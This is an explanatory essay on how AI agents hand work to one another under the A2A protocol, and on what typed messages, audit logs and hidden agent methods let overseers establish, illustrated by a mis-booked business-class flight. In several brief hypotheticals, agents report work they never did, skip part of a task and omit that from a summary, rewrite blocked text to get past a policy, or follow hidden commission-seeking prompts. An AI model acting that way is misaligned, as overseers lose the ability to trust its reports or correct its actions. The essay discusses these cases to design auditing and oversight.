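# Observability and hidden methods in handoffs between AI agents

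## How AI agents hand work to one another, and what is recorded

In a handoff, one AI agent transfers a task to another, along with the context the task needs and some authority to act on it. The delegating agent passes the task on, and the receiving agent takes it up. The company or person operating the receiving agent is the provider. Both agents may run inside a single program, or they may belong to companies whose only contact is the messages their software exchanges. In the second case, the delegating side typically knows what the receiving agent offers to do and what it sends back, but little about how it works.

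In April 2025, Google published the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), a common format for handoffs between companies. *Announcing the Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* gives the example of a manager who asks an agent to find candidates for a software job, which the agent does by working with other agents. A year later, the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reported more than 150 supporting organisations and production use in several industries. The number of supporting organisations does not measure how much work agents pass to one another through A2A.

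Discussions of these handoffs often use the terms observability and auditability. Observability is how much people can tell about a system's behaviour from the signals it emits. Auditability is more demanding because it requires a surviving record that lets an outsider establish what happened, whether it was allowed and who was responsible. An auditor may be unable to establish the last two even when a system emits many signals.

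### Agents, tool calls and schemas

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that works towards a goal in steps. The model itself only produces text, so to search for flights or charge a card, it writes a tool call, which is a request to run a named operation with particular arguments. The program runs the operation and returns the result to the model, which then chooses the next action.

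Ordinary software breaks easily when it receives arguments in the wrong form, so developers describe in advance what each operation accepts. That description is a schema, a machine-checkable statement of the fields a message must have and the type of each. A tool call whose arguments must fit a schema is a typed tool call. Here is a schema for a flight request, written in JSON, a plain-text format for labelled data:

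```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "from":          { "type": "string" },
    "to":            { "type": "string" },
    "date":          { "type": "string" },
    "max_price_eur": { "type": "number" }
  },
  "required": ["from", "to", "date", "max_price_eur"]
}
```

This message is valid:

```json
{ "from": "HAM", "to": "LIS", "date": "2026-11-14", "max_price_eur": 150 }
```

The next one is invalid, because its last field holds a word where the schema demands a number:

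```json
{ "from": "HAM", "to": "LIS", "date": "2026-11-14", "max_price_eur": "cheap" }
```

A program can reject the second message without knowing anything about air travel. The same program would accept a flight from Hamburg to Hamburg, or a price limit of 15,000 euros from a traveller who meant to spend 150, because it checks only the form of a message, not whether it is true, sensible or authorised.

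A handoff can look just like a typed tool call. The delegating agent calls "ask the booking agent" the same way it would call "search flights", with arguments that fit a schema, and waits for a result. But while a search function runs the steps its programmer wrote, a receiving agent decides which tools to use, when to come back with a question, and whether to pass part of the job to another agent, which is called re-delegation.

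### The flight example

*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) describes a small case in which this freedom goes wrong. The paper is a working draft (version 01, 7 September 2026) that Kühlewind and Birkholz submitted as individuals to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. In the example, a user asks an agent to book a cheap flight. That agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent. The user ends up with a non-cancellable business-class ticket.

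The user wants a refund and must work out whom to ask. The user's own agent may have garbled the request, the agency's agent may have ignored it, or the airline's agent may have sold something nobody had ordered. Kühlewind and Birkholz argue that the user cannot tell which happened unless the records link what the user wanted to what each agent passed on and did.

This user might want to see three things. The first is the messages, meaning what each agent asked the next one for and what came back. The second is the actions taken in the world, such as the seat the airline's system reserved and the charge on the user's card. The third is the method each agent used to get from request to action, consisting of its model, prompts (the standing instructions its provider gave it), memory, tools and reasoning.

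Records of what agents said, what they did and why they did it cannot substitute for one another. An agent may report a booking that never took place, which the airline's reservation system can reveal without any message log. Even a full record of messages and actions may not show why an agent bought business class. The messages and the charge could be identical whether economy was sold out, the model misread a field, or the provider told its agent to prefer fares that pay a commission.

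### Handoffs inside one program

Suppose a travel company runs a general assistant and a booking specialist in the same framework, a library of ready-made code for building agents. When the assistant hands over, the framework passes the specialist the whole conversation so far, rather than a summary, and the specialist takes over the conversation with the user. The company's own program also runs every tool call that either agent makes, so it can log the messages, the actions and a good part of the method: both agents' prompts, the list of tools, and whatever reasoning text the model's maker makes available.

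It is the company that has this view. The assistant, having left the conversation, may learn nothing more about the booking at all.

A log of this kind is most useful as a trace, a linked record of the steps in one run that shows which step caused which. In a trace, the record of a card charge links to the tool call that made it, which links to the model's decision, which links to the user's request. A list of timestamped events would include the same charge and request but not connect them. A single operator can build a trace fairly easily because it owns every component and can have each one put the same identifier on its records.

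A second arrangement also stays inside one program but returns much less to the delegating agent. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can start a sub-agent for a side task. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, the sub-agent works in its own context (the text its model has in view) and returns only a summary. According to an Anthropic developer guide, a sub-agent begins with a fresh conversation unless it is a fork, a copy that inherits its parent's conversation. Either way, the intermediate tool calls and their results stay inside the sub-agent, and only its final message reaches the parent. For example, a research sub-agent can go through dozens of files while the parent receives a short report.

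Sub-agents keep the main conversation from filling up with search results and file contents. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* compares them to browser tabs, which let someone follow a tangent without losing the main thread. But this also hides the material from the parent agent, much as if someone had concealed it deliberately. If a sub-agent skips half the files and leaves that out of its report, the parent can't check the report without redoing the work.

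The person running Claude Code is better placed than the parent agent to learn what a sub-agent did, because the sub-agent's tool calls happened in a session that person controls, and a record of them is at least obtainable. Within one program, the people responsible for a delegating agent can usually find out much more than the agent itself sees. Most of that advantage disappears when the receiving agent belongs to another company.

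### Handoffs between companies

A2A is designed for this last situation. Its current version, 1.0, dates from 12 March 2026, according to Ghumare's developer guide *A2A v1.0* (2026). The protocol became a hosted project of the Agentic AI Foundation on 17 August 2026, as the foundation announced in *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026). The foundation also hosts the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting an agent to tools and data. The two protocols are complementary. A booking agent might receive a job over A2A and then use MCP to query a fare database, and the client would see only the A2A exchange.

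The rules are in the A2A Protocol Working Group's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, which uses four main objects.

The **Agent Card** is a file that the provider publishes, normally at a fixed address on its website. It gives the agent's name, description and version, the addresses at which it accepts requests, how to authenticate, and a list of skills. The specification's sample card, for a route-planning agent, lists a skill called "Traffic-Aware Route Optimizer" with example requests. The card has no field for the model, the prompts or the tools, and the specification advises providers to keep internal implementation details out of it. A provider may sign the card, which lets a client detect tampering and confirm who published it, but the signature doesn't show that the description is accurate.

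A **Message** is one communication between the two sides, made up of parts. Each part holds exactly one of four things: free text, the raw contents of a file, a link to a file, or structured data. A2A handoffs always have a typed outer envelope, with required fields for an identifier, a sender role and the parts, but the contents may be ordinary prose, a photograph or a spreadsheet. Two parties who want typed contents have to arrange that themselves. In one worked example, a client asks for a list of open IT support tickets and attaches a schema for the reply. The structured list comes back as a string in a text part.

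A **Task** is the unit of work. The receiving side creates it, gives it an identifier and reports its state as the work goes on. An **Artifact** is what the task produces, such as a document, an image or a set of data.

A task begins as submitted and moves to working. It may pause as "input required" if the receiving agent needs more information, such as the destination for a flight booking. It may also pause as "authorisation required" if the agent needs a permission or credential, which can include a person's approval before a destructive action. A task ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected, and then accepts no further messages. A ninth value is a placeholder for an unknown state. The client may ask to cancel a running task, but the specification does not guarantee that the cancellation will succeed.

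The receiving agent reports these states itself. "Completed" means that the agent has declared the task finished, so the client has to judge whether it was done properly by checking the artifact or the task's actual effects.

The remaining details stay hidden by design. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lists "opaque execution" among its guiding principles. Agents work together using the skills they advertise and the messages they exchange, and none has to reveal its reasoning, its plans or how its tools are built. An opaque agent shows only its declared skills, its messages and its results. Ghumare writes that the client gets "a card, a task ID, and the states it passes through". The principle does not forbid disclosure, so a provider could send its reasoning along with the result, but many prefer not to for commercial and security reasons.

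The record of messages between agents can also be incomplete. The Task object has a history field, but the receiving agent decides which messages go into it, and messages from before the task existed may never be included. Under the specification, clients should not rely on this history unless the two sides have made a separate agreement. A client that loses its connection can miss status updates, providers may delete old tasks, and a receiving agent may answer a simple request with a single message without creating a task. The specification recommends that agents keep audit trails for sensitive operations, but it does not define what a trail contains or give the client a right to read one.

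A careful delegating agent keeps its own copy of everything it sends and receives. That copy reliably records only its exchange with the receiving agent. If the receiving agent re-delegates, it opens a separate task with a separate identifier on another party's server, and a Task object has no dedicated field for naming the third agent. The provider could add the name as optional metadata or leave it out.

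### The flight in typed messages

The booking from the IETF draft might look as follows in A2A's format, with an invented route and invented prices. The user types a request for a cheap flight from Hamburg to Lisbon on 14 November. The user's agent takes "cheap" to mean at most 150 euros and sends this to the booking agency's agent:

```json
{
  "message": {
    "messageId": "msg-1",
    "role": "ROLE_USER",
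    "parts": [{
      "data": { "from": "HAM", "to": "LIS",
                "date": "2026-11-14", "max_price_eur": 150 },
      "mediaType": "application/json"
    }]
  }
}
```

The agency's agent opens a task and writes a message of its own to the airline's agent. The airline's schema treats a price ceiling as optional, so this message is valid without one:

```json
{
  "message": {
    "messageId": "msg-2",
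    "role": "ROLE_USER",
    "parts": [{
      "data": { "from": "HAM", "to": "LIS",
                "date": "2026-11-14", "passengers": 1 },
      "mediaType": "application/json"
    }]
  }
}
```

The airline's agent books a seat and returns the details. The agency's agent copies them into an artifact, marks its own task as completed and replies to the user's agent:

```json
{
  "task": {
    "id": "task-81",
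    "contextId": "ctx-12",
    "status": { "state": "TASK_STATE_COMPLETED" },
    "artifacts": [{
      "artifactId": "ticket-1",
      "parts": [{
        "data": { "booking": "QX7P2M", "cabin": "business",
                  "price_eur": 640, "cancellable": false },
        "mediaType": "application/json"
      }]
    }]
  }
}
```

Every message here fits its schema, and no agent reported an error. The user's agent has the first and last messages, which show that it asked for a fare of 150 euros or less and got one of 640 euros. The agency and the airline have the second message. Anyone who could read all three would see that the agency did not pass on the price limit.

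They would still not know why. The agency's agent may have dropped the field by mistake. It may have searched, found nothing under 150 euros and decided that any seat was better than none. Or it may have been following a prompt to favour expensive tickets. To find out, they would need to know the agent's method, which stays with the agency under A2A.

Both requests have "ROLE_USER" in the role field, which in A2A means only that the message comes from the client. The client is the traveller's agent in the first request and the agency's agent in the second, and no field in either message shows what the traveller agreed to. The agency's agent could have paused its task in the "authorisation required" state before spending 640 euros of someone else's money, and the traveller's agent could then have asked the traveller. A2A allows this pause but leaves the receiving agent to decide whether to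 use it.

To join these messages into a single trace, all three companies would have to pass along the same identifier and write it into their own records, roughly as Kühlewind and Birkholz propose.

People disagree about how much of the work agents hand to one another should be visible, and to whom. Some hold that typed handoffs are enough for an audit, because a complete record of what passed between agents lets an outsider find where a job went wrong. Others hold that each side may reasonably keep its method hidden, since the client is buying a result and the prompts, tools and data behind it belong to the provider. A third view is that delegating to an agent whose workings are hidden weakens human oversight however good the messages are, because the people responsible cannot see why the agent acted or step in before it does.

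## The case that typed handoffs are enough for an audit

People who think typed handoffs are enough argue that an auditor has to find out what task each agent received, what it returned and what it did in the world, and that none of this requires the agent's prompts or reasoning. A shopkeeper who receives the wrong goods compares the order with the delivery note and the invoice, and usually doesn't need to question the warehouse clerk. In the case of the traveller with the business-class ticket, the messages alone show that the agency dropped the price limit.

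Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) give the strictest version of this principle in *Auditing Emergent LLM-Agent Collaboration through Cooperation—Obligation Coupling*. They designed iCORE, a format for recording the work of several cooperating agents. They accept that private prompts, hidden reasoning and an agent's habits in choosing tools may all influence what it does. In iCORE, however, none of these can support a claim about work done unless its effect appears as something observable, such as a message, a tool result or a test report. An agent's private conclusion that a fare is the cheapest can't support such a claim until the agent produces, say, the list of fares it compared. The audit leaves out hidden reasoning because it isn't evidence that anything happened, not to protect trade secrets.

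### Handoffs as contracts

Engineers reach a similar position for practical reasons. *AGENTOPS01-BP02 Design multi-agent handoff procedures with human-in-the-loop escalation*, a guidance page from Amazon Web Services (AWS), describes a handoff as "a data contract before it is a workflow step". The sending and receiving agents have to agree on what the handoff will contain. Otherwise, the receiving agent either asks for more information, which adds round trips, or guesses, which adds errors. AWS recommends a fixed package containing a description of the task, the work already completed, stored material from earlier steps and the reason for the handoff. It also recommends giving the package's schema a version number so that the receiving agent can reject anything malformed.

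*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes a booking much like the traveller's. A contractor asks a company's assistant for a flight to a conference in Sydney. If the assistant passes the request on as plain text, the booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and books business class from the wrong airport. If the assistant has to fill in a form with fields for departure airport and cabin class, the booking agent finds both empty and asks before booking. The example is invented, and Reid and colleagues concede that the plain-text system may look badly designed. They also value structured handoffs because they give the operator a fixed point at which to attach logs and checks.

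A contract can cover more than the details of the job. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) requires every handoff to separate what the sender has verified from what it supposes, and to list the known gaps in its evidence. The handoff must also name who may decide on changes and limit how many times agents can pass the task on. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (2026) also requires the recipient to recheck the evidence and obtain its own authority for the task, rather than inherit the sender's. For example, an agent that verifies an engineering design may not treat a simulation program's exit status as proof that the design passed.

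### What a validator can check

A validator, the program that checks a message against its schema, can catch missing fields and wrong types. It can also check that a number is within a set range and that a value is on a permitted list. A stricter schema for the flight could require a price limit, reject negative numbers and allow only "economy" or "business" as the cabin.

Schemas can also express conditional rules. In July 2026, the MCP standard adopted a fuller version of the schema language, JSON Schema 2020-12. Caldeira (2026), in *Improving tool-call reliability with JSON Schema 2020-12*, demonstrates it for the Agentic AI Foundation with an invented bank that requires an approval code for transfers above 10,000 dollars. In one version of the bank's transfer tool, this rule appears only in a written description of the field. In the other, it is part of the schema, which in shortened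 form looks like this:

```json
{
  "if": {
    "required": ["amount"],
    "properties": { "amount": { "exclusiveMinimum": 10000 } }
  },
  "then": { "required": ["compliance_approval_code"] }
}
```

Caldeira sent both versions a transfer of 12,500 dollars without a code. Neither made the transfer at first, because the bank's ledger enforces the rule regardless of version. The version with the written description returned only "transfer rejected". The stricter version named the missing field, the agent added a code from the user's prompt, and the second attempt succeeded. An auditor could see from a log of that exchange which rule the first attempt broke and how the second met it.

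The approval code in this demonstration is a fixed value printed in the schema itself, so any program that reads the schema could supply it. Caldeira notes that a real bank would have to verify the approval on its own server. Schema validation can confirm that a code is present and correctly formed, but not that anyone approved the transfer.

### What a valid message leaves open

A message can pass every check and still be false. *When JSON Is Not Enough* (Li, 2026) tested this with 300 synthetic restaurant orders, which four openly available models had to convert into JSON. When the software enforced the schema, every output was valid, but the best model got the order exactly right only 81.3% of the time and the weakest 2%. One model turned "Two vegan bowls, only one with avocado" into two bowls with avocado. Another accepted satay noodles for a customer with a peanut allergy. The menu was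 tiny and the models were weak by current standards, so these rates are weak evidence of how a modern ordering system would perform. But no ordinary schema check would catch errors of this kind, because every field held a valid value.

Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026), in *The Structured Output Benchmark*, found a similar gap in a wider test of 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models had to extract facts from documents and transcripts and enter them into a given schema. Almost all outputs were valid, but the best model got only 83.0% of values exactly right on written text, and the best score on meeting transcripts was 23.7%. Part of the gap comes from strict scoring, which counts "United States" as wrong if the answer key has "American". Singh and colleagues also switched off the models' reasoning or set it to the minimum, so the results probably understate what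 the models can do.

Enforcing a schema can make errors harder to notice. In tests on small models, *The Constraint Tax* (2026) found that enforcement produced more valid outputs but shifted errors into answers that were valid but wrong. A validator catches malformed messages, but these wrong answers pass validation and reach the next agent.

An audit may also need to establish how a value came to be in the message. The traveller's agent passed on a limit of 150 euros, but not the word "cheap" from which it had inferred that limit. Reid and colleagues, who strongly favour structured handoffs, recommend logging what each agent inferred from its input as well as the input itself, so that investigators can find where a fabrication began. This goes beyond recording declared inputs and outputs.

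Free text creates a different problem, because a "notes" field that is only required to contain text will accept a customer's medical history or an instruction meant to hijack the next agent. Reid and colleagues write that validation limits the ways confidential information can leak but does not eliminate them.

Restrictions can also disappear when agents summarise a task. *Signed but Not Safe* (2026) cites a study by Wang and colleagues in which handoff summaries kept the facts but lost the markers that limited how the next agent could use them. Stating the limits explicitly reduced privacy leaks, but a typed JSON schema did not reliably work better than free text. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) found that restrictions could weaken or vanish when agents shortened a handoff, even if they kept the schema. Defenders of typed handoffs can reply that a restriction should have its own required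 field, which would have stopped the booking agency from omitting the price limit, but this works only for restrictions that someone foresaw when writing the schema.

A valid message also does not prove that the work took place. A receiving agent may report something it never did, or pass the job on without declaring it. Honest agents can also lose track of what remains. *Do Not Restart* (2026) studied handoffs in which a cheaper model passes unfinished work to a stronger one under a contract listing the remaining changes to stored data. The contracts included 62 of the 68 changes in the audited sample. The six omissions were implied updates that did not mention the item concerned. Later checks blocked four of these, but the other two led to false reports of completion. The tool schemas did not cover information that an agent had to give a user in conversation.

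### Linking claims about work to evidence

iCORE is an attempt to close this last gap without opening up the agents. It keeps one graph of observable interactions, containing each action and what it produced, and another of obligations, containing each piece of work, its status and the agent responsible. An audit map connects them. Each change in the status of a piece of work must link to an action and to evidence that passes a check chosen in advance. For the flight, the obligation might be to find a seat for at most 150 euros, and the agency's agent could settle it only by supplying a fare quote that passes the check.

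Zhang and colleagues tested what an auditor loses without this combined record. In simulated runs, a monitor with access only to the interactions scored 0.810 out of 1 at detecting unsupported work, on a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. It scored zero at detecting work that should have gone to a different agent. A monitor with the full record scored 1 on both, which is unsurprising because that record defines what counts as unsupported or badly assigned. The first monitor's scores are more informative, since they show that an auditor with only a message log can miss a whole class of failures.

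Even a complete iCORE record guarantees a correct result only if its checks are adequate. When Zhang and colleagues weakened the checks so that they accepted a wrong result with 65% probability, the overall audit score fell only from 0.818 to 0.812, while task performance fell from 1.000 to 0.704. If observables are enough for an audit, the remedy is a better check on results, which still does not require access to the agents' reasoning.

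The experiments are very different from a dispute between companies. iCORE assumes that all agents cooperate and have no strategic interests of their own, whereas a booking agency may earn a commission on expensive tickets. The tests with a real language model used a very small one that chose from a list of ready-made actions.

### What an audit verdict contains

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, work backwards from the verdict that an auditor has to reach. In their view, no system can be accountable unless it is auditable. They write the verdict as

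V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

where s is the action under audit, c is its context, ν is either "comply" or "violate" under a stated policy, r is the component or chain responsible, and σ is the guarantee that protects the record from alteration. Each part depends on a different property, or dimension, of the system and its record.

| Dimension | Auditor's question | Main measures | In the flight example |
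|---|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability (s) | What happened? | Share of relevant actions recorded; share of necessary fields that survive | The fare and cabin, as well as the fact of a booking |
| Lifecycle coverage (c) | In what context? | Share of phases observed; amount missing | Failed searches, retries and requests for approval |
| Policy checkability (ν) | Did it comply? | Share of policies that the record can decide; delay in detecting a breach | The price limit alongside the final fare |
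| Responsibility attribution (r) | Who was responsible? | Share of actions with a complete chain; average length of chain recovered | A chain from the airline's agent back to the traveller |
| Evidence integrity (σ) | Can the auditor trust the record? | Strength of protection; cost of verification | Protection against edits after the complaint |

Nian and colleagues grade integrity from 0 to 3. At level 0, someone can change an entry without detection. At level 1, nobody can delete or reorder entries. At level 2, a digital fingerprint links each entry to the others, so altering one breaks the links that follow. At level 3, digital signatures let an outsider verify the record without relying on the system that produced it. A2A handoffs don't reach level 3 by default. *Signed but Not Safe* points out that the protocol defines no integrity fields for messages or artifacts, so companies have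 to add their own protection.

A system counts as auditable when its measures reach thresholds chosen for each deployment. Nian and colleagues do not say how high to set these thresholds, and they argue informally that five dimensions are sufficient but do not prove it.

For all five, the auditor needs a record of tool calls, outside requests, file operations, database queries, approvals and delegations, but does not need to read a prompt or a chain of thought. Nian and colleagues also argue that ordinary monitoring is not enough, and their example supports the case for typed records. A dashboard can display every prompt and tool name and still omit the approvals and the caller's identity. Showing more of an agent's method would not supply those fields.

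Lifecycle coverage, however, requires much more than the messages between companies. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that drafts an email, is blocked by a policy, rewrites the text and then gets a person's approval to send it. An auditor who sees only the sent email cannot tell an ordinary success from an attempt to get around the policy. Blocked attempts and retries are actions, but they happen inside the provider's system, where an A2A client would not normally see them. Typed handoffs are therefore enough only if the provider also keeps a typed record of what happened between receiving the task and returning the result.

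### What the record can decide

Nian and colleagues analyze only structural policies, such as "This tool requires prior approval," which a program can check from recorded fields. The result is comply, violate or undecidable (⊥).

Their Proposition 1 gives a condition for the third outcome. Let F_π be the set of fields needed to decide policy π, and let S_π be the nonempty set of steps whose records could supply them. For each step s, let F̂(s; L) be the fields recoverable from the log L. If some field f in F_π is missing from F̂(s; L) for every s in S_π, then π(L) = ⊥.

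The proof is short. Deciding π requires every member of F_π to appear somewhere in the fields recovered from S_π, so if f appears in none of them, the policy is undecidable. Nian and colleagues call this "not a deep result", and it follows almost directly from their definition of decidable. In practice, though, it means that logging more events cannot compensate for a field that the schema leaves out.

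*PRAXIS* (2026) is a system of agents for biological research. Its agents exchange validated messages with a provenance field that records where the contents came from. When the developers removed this field, every message still had the information needed to reach its destination, but measured audit completeness fell to 0%. It probably fell all the way to zero because the measure requires provenance in every message.

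The proposition both limits and supports the case for typed handoffs. It supports the case because an auditor can check a structural policy without any information from inside the agent, as long as the handoff contains every field the policy uses. Three possible rules for the flight show the extent of this support.

Suppose the rule is that the fare must not exceed the limit in the request. The auditor needs `max_price_eur` and `price_eur`, and the traveller's own agent has both in its log. The limit is €150 and the fare is €640, so the booking violates the rule whatever the agency's reason for buying the ticket.

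Now suppose that nobody may buy a non-cancellable ticket without the traveller's prior approval. The log shows that the ticket is non-cancellable but has no field for approval, so the rule is undecidable. The absence could mean that nobody asked, or that somebody asked and nobody recorded the answer. A required field would separate the two:

```json
{
  "approval": {
    "status": "none",
    "purchase_id": "QX7P2M",
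    "approved_price_eur": null
  }
}
```

Since "none" is a permitted value, a missing approval is now recorded explicitly, and the auditor can find a violation. The purchase identifier matters because an approval elsewhere in the log might be for a different purchase, such as a hotel. The traveller's agent should keep this record itself, since any approval would pass through it. However, even a complete log can fail to show on whose authority an agent acted.

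A rule that the agency must book the cheapest suitable fare available is harder to audit. The agency could add a field called `cheapest_available_eur` and enter 640. Every necessary field would then be present, and an automated check would pass. But that number comes from the company under audit, which could have sent the same message even if a 140-euro seat was on sale at the time. A signature would prove that the agency made the claim and that nobody had changed it since, but not that the claim was true. To verify it, the auditor needs an independent source, such as the airline's record of the fares on sale.

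This is still not a reason to inspect the agency's prompts. The auditor needs a second source for the fares, and the airline can provide one without the agency revealing its method. A rule against favouring tickets because they pay a commission is different, since the same purchase could comply with the rule or break it depending on why the agent chose it. Rule-makers can sometimes avoid this problem by writing a rule about results, such as the cheapest-fare rule. Where they can't, typed records will not show whether the agent complied. Nian and colleagues leave policies that depend on meaning or context as an open problem, such as a ban on disclosing information that could identify a customer.

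### Evidence for the framework

To find out how far existing systems are from this standard, Nian and colleagues used Agent Audit, a program that scans source code for security weaknesses. It reported 617 findings, 269 of them critical, in six open-source agent projects. About 64% of all findings concerned tools that accept unchecked input from a language model. Nian and colleagues argue that such a tool cannot produce a trustworthy record of its actions, so a system with poor security is also hard to audit.

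The link is plausible but indirect, because the scan did not measure whether anyone could audit a real run. It also flagged potential faults in code, not observed failures, and some may be false alarms. When a later version of the program scanned OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, automatic sorting classed 615 of 680 findings as likely false positives. Most of those reflected deliberate choices in OpenClaw's plugin system, so the proportion may differ in the six projects. Still, the 617 findings are better read as a sign of weak foundations than as a count of auditability failures.

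A second study tested whether keeping proper records would slow agents down too much. Aegis, a gateway between an agent and its tools, inspects each call before it runs and then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. It also writes a signed, hash-chained record of the call. Over 1,000 calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of delays were no more than 23.1 milliseconds. A language model typically takes one to 30 seconds to respond, so the delay is negligible. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls.

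Given these results, overhead is a weak objection to recording actions, at least for a company that controls its own agents. The measured times include the automatic steps but not the wait for a human reviewer. Aegis records which agent made a call more reliably than it records the chain of delegations behind the call. A traveller cannot install a gateway inside the booking agency, so the agency would have to run one and agree to share its records.

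The remaining experiments concern cases where the logs are missing. A language model generates each piece of text by sampling from a set of probabilities. Implicit execution tracing slightly alters those probabilities according to a key, which leaves a statistical pattern in the text. An auditor with the matching registry can later estimate which agent wrote which passage. In groups of four to six agents, the method correctly attributed 81.8% to 86.7% of the text.

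Attribution scores fell sharply, to between 21.5% and 24.5%, after the researchers removed all agent identifiers. Other methods scored at most 4.2%. A blind guess among four to six agents who wrote equal amounts would be right 17% to 25% of the time, although the other methods' low scores suggest that the measure is stricter than this comparison assumes. Attribution at this level is too weak to settle a dispute. The method also has to add its pattern while the agents write, so every provider in the chain would need to cooperate.

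Tracing of this kind can suggest who wrote a passage, but not whether the action behind it was allowed. It also cannot recover an approval field that nobody recorded and that left no trace elsewhere. Signing an old log doesn't solve the problem either, because a signature added after the traveller's complaint cannot show whether the log was changed before it was signed.

Nian and colleagues built all three tools themselves and tested them separately on open-source or experimental systems. They have not yet shown, on a single deployed system with known violations, that an auditor can find the violations and identify who was responsible from the record alone.

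## The case for letting each side keep its method hidden

A2A's designers treat the secrecy of an agent's method as a goal in its own right. They aim to "preserve opacity" because they think it improves security and protects intellectual property. An early version of the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* calls the agents "potentially opaque". The emphasis on opacity grew after the launch. Opacity was not among the five design principles Google named in its 2025 announcement, though Google did want agents to cooperate without sharing memory, tools or context. *The Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol*, a later technical guide, lists opacity as a sixth principle.

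According to an O'Reilly article, an exchange counts as opaque even if the receiving agent shares some of its reasoning, as long as that agent decides what to reveal. Defenders of opacity are therefore arguing for the agent's right to make that decision. They have several reasons, and some are much better than others.

### Copying, attacks and other people's data

A business may want to hide its method because methods are expensive to develop and easy to copy. A booking agency may rent the same model as its rivals and search the same fare databases. Its advantage might lie in a few pages of prompts, rewritten after hundreds of failed bookings. A client that reads those pages can give them to its own agent, and the agency can't take them back. Trade-secret law generally protects such material only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, so routine disclosure could also end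 that protection.

However, the same secrecy covers things that deserve no protection. The agency's prompt could also include an instruction to prefer fares that pay a commission, and the agency would have a stronger motive to hide that than a clever search technique. The risk of copying justifies keeping prompts from clients and competitors, but not from everyone.

Hiding an agent's methods helps security because attackers can use details of how it works. Suppose a prompt tells the agency's agent to approve refunds below 200 euros without review. Anyone who reads that prompt can avoid review by asking for 199 euros. A list of the agent's tools shows attackers which operations they could try to trigger. If an attacker takes over one company's agent, hiding methods also limits what that agent can reveal about its partners.

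Security engineers have long distrusted protection that relies on secrecy. In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy learns how it works. OWASP, a software security non-profit, advises developers in its 2025 list of major risks for language models not to treat a system prompt as a secret or rely on it as a security control. The agents that NVIDIA's testers exploited, most of them connected to chat services, typically had no proper access control, could run arbitrary code, had no limits on outgoing network connections or held secrets in plain text. Hiding the prompt would not have fixed any of these faults. The refund rule needs a check on the agency's server, which would make a leaked prompt much less damaging.

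Opacity can also protect people outside the handoff. In IBM's explainer *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?*, Caballar and Stryker list data privacy and intellectual property among the benefits of opacity. The agency's agent may consult notes about earlier customers or fares that another company negotiated, and a full trace of its work could reveal them to the traveller.

This is a strong reason to remove other customers' data from a trace before sharing it, but a weaker reason to withhold the whole trace. Removing personal details from free text takes a lot of work, though, and sometimes fails. Opacity can also harm the client's privacy, because it conceals what the provider does with the client's data. The traveller, for example, cannot see whether the agency's agent has stored the trip in its memory or sent it to another company.

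### Hiding details so that they can change

Software engineers also hide how each part of a program works so that they can change it without having to change the other parts. David Parnas made the classic argument for this in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972), which compares two designs for a program that produces an alphabetical index of lines of text. The first design divides the program into the steps of the work, such as reading, rearranging and sorting, and every part relies on the same format for storing lines. In the second, each part hides a design decision from the rest. A programmer who changes how the program stores lines has to change every part of the first design but only one part of the second.

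The same applies to a handoff. Suppose the traveller's agent learns that the agency always searches three fare databases, and starts reading the second database's results from a trace. When the agency replaces that database, the traveller's agent breaks, even though the agency still sells the same tickets. If the traveller's agent relies only on the declared request and result, the agency can change its databases, prompts or model without warning anyone.

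That last freedom is less attractive for AI agents than for Parnas's index program. A programmer can state precisely what a sorting module must do and test whether its replacement does it, but nobody can fully specify how a language model will interpret "cheap". A new model may therefore fit the old schema and still book different flights, leaving the client to deal with a change it could not foresee. A version number or a notice of major changes would help without exposing the method.

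Parnas's argument also concerns what other parts of a program depend on, not what people may read. Open-source projects publish their code while telling users to rely only on the documented interface. A provider could similarly show an auditor its internal records without having other agents rely on them. Information hiding supports a narrow interface between agents, but it does not by itself support secrecy from people.

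### Cooperation between competitors

Defenders of opacity also argue that without it, competitors would not connect their agents. More than 50 companies supported A2A at launch, including several direct competitors. Datadog and New Relic both sell software for monitoring computer systems, and Accenture and Deloitte compete for consulting work. Either pair seems unlikely to agree to a standard that required each company to show the other its prompts.

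The launch is still only indirect evidence for this. None of the partners whose endorsements Google printed gave protecting proprietary methods as a reason for joining. Most talked about integration and scale, and Neo4j, a database company, wanted interactions between agents to be "explainable and trustworthy". The partners never had to choose between an opaque A2A and a version with compulsory disclosure, so their support doesn't show how many would have refused to join the latter. Many rules are also possible between full disclosure to competitors and no disclosure at all.

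### Why model providers hide reasoning

The companies that make language models have faced these questions longer than most agent providers. Their models often write a chain of thought, or reasoning text, before they answer or act. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, it showed users only a model-written summary of the chain of thought.

OpenAI gave its reasons for hiding the raw chain of thought from users in *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024). It wanted to read the raw text for signs of trouble, such as a plan to manipulate the user, and it thought this would work only if the model could express its thoughts freely. Training the chain of thought to be polite and compliant might teach the model to leave out what a monitor needs to see. But untrained reasoning could contain material that OpenAI did not want to show users. OpenAI also cited user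 experience and "competitive advantage" as factors, and conceded that the decision had disadvantages.

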